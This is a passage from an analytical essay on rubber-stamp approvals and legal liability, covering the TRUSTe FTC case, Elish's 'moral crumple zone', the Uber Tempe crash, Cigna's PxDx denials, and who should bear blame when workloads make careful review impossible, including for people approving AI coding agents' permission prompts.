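Suppose an insurer's doctors approve 1,000 denials without properly reviewing them, and careful doctors would have reversed 100. Cancelling all the decisions gives every patient a new review, and 900 are denied again. Damages for unpaid treatment help only the 100 patients who were wrongly denied, and they first have to find out that they were. A fine can take all 1,000 denials into account, but the patients may receive none of the money. Cancellation is therefore the best remedy if the organisation can still repeat the review, and the worst if the harm has already happened, as when a bank has sold someone's house to another family.

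Cancelling a payment is harder still, because a supplier that relied on the approval can usually keep the money.

A company can be penalized for deception if it falsely claims to follow a practice, even a voluntary one. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe had told the public that it checked those sites every year, but it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times. No statute required the checks, but TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 because it had said it was doing them. A company that advertises "a human approves every payment our agent makes" takes the same risk if a script gives the approvals.

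If nobody outside the company has heard of the policy, usually only the company can enforce it. The supplier has no complaint, because it got paid. Shareholders lose a little money if the invoice was fraudulent, but they can't normally sue over one employee's careless approval. But a listed company's approval policy may be one of the accounting controls that American law requires, and an insurer may refuse to cover a fraud if the insurance contract required the company to verify new bank details and nobody did. The patients can sue over Cigna's promise largely because, they say, it appeared in the plans themselves. If it had appeared only in an internal manual, they would have had much less to sue over, although they could still have relied on California's statute.

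### The moral crumple zone

Remedies aimed at the person who signed may punish the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame despite having had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automated flight had prepared them badly. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors.

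A later case largely fits the pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez was partly at fault, but she was the only person convicted.

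Approval duties can create the same situation. If a careful review takes six minutes, 60,000 claims a month would need about 35 full-time doctors. A single director who signs all of them cannot review them properly, however conscientious. If a regulator disciplines the director, the insurer can appoint another and keep the process. An organisation might even value the approver mainly as someone to blame, and stricter penalties for approvers would then make the arrangement more attractive to it.

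Elish's objection doesn't excuse every hollow approval. A manager who gets two requests a week and clicks through both has no such defence, and the American lawyers whom judges fined over invented citations could have checked those citations in minutes. Even an approver with an impossible workload can refuse to sign a statement they know to be false. Stephan still swore to things that nobody had given him time to check. It is harder to blame someone who only clicked "approve" and might have lost their job for slowing the queue.

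### Making those who set the workload liable

Arguably, liability should also fall on whoever set the workload and the targets. The law already does this in places. In the 2012 settlement, the banks agreed to employ enough people, give them reasonable time to prepare and check affidavits, and not pay incentives that rewarded volume over care. The Cigna patients are suing the insurer, not its medical directors. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to. The Court allowed a defence for an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation. Applied to approvals, that rule would protect the overloaded approver but not the person who could have hired more reviewers.

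Identifying that person can be difficult. At Cigna, according to ProPublica, a team under a former pediatrician, Alan Muney, developed the list, the legal department approved the idea, and medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Doctors could have ended up spending 1.2 seconds on a claim without any single manager ordering it. Making the company liable avoids the need to find one responsible person, but a large company may treat the fine as a business expense. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

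A court would also need to know how fast is too fast. Almost anyone would reject 1.2 seconds for a medical judgement, but a company could plausibly defend thirty seconds for a simple invoice. One solution is to measure how long careful reviewers take when they have no targets. A company that assigns more reviews than anyone could finish at that pace should have to explain how it expected them to get done. Companies could get around a ban on quotas by dropping written targets and relying on a long queue to pressure reviewers, so a positive duty to provide enough time, like the banks', is better.

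Moving all the liability to the employer would remove the approver's reason to object. A better rule would reduce the approver's liability only if they had told the employer, preferably in writing, that they couldn't review the requests properly. Such a warning would also make it hard for the employer to claim ignorance. Approvers who give one would need protection against dismissal, since few people will risk their job to improve their legal position.

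AI agents complicate the reply because the approver often sets the workload too. A developer who starts ten coding agents at once has chosen to receive ten streams of permission prompts and can hardly blame a manager for the result. But the manager shares the blame if the team's deadlines are based on everyone running ten agents.

When a hollow approval breaches only company policy, the people who set the approver's workload often also decide whom to discipline. If a finance director cuts the team from four people to one and the remaining manager starts approving requests without reading them, the director can dismiss the manager and report the problem solved. Internal auditors who report to the board could prevent this by recording the number of requests per approver alongside each hollow approval they find, so that the board also asks the director about the cuts.
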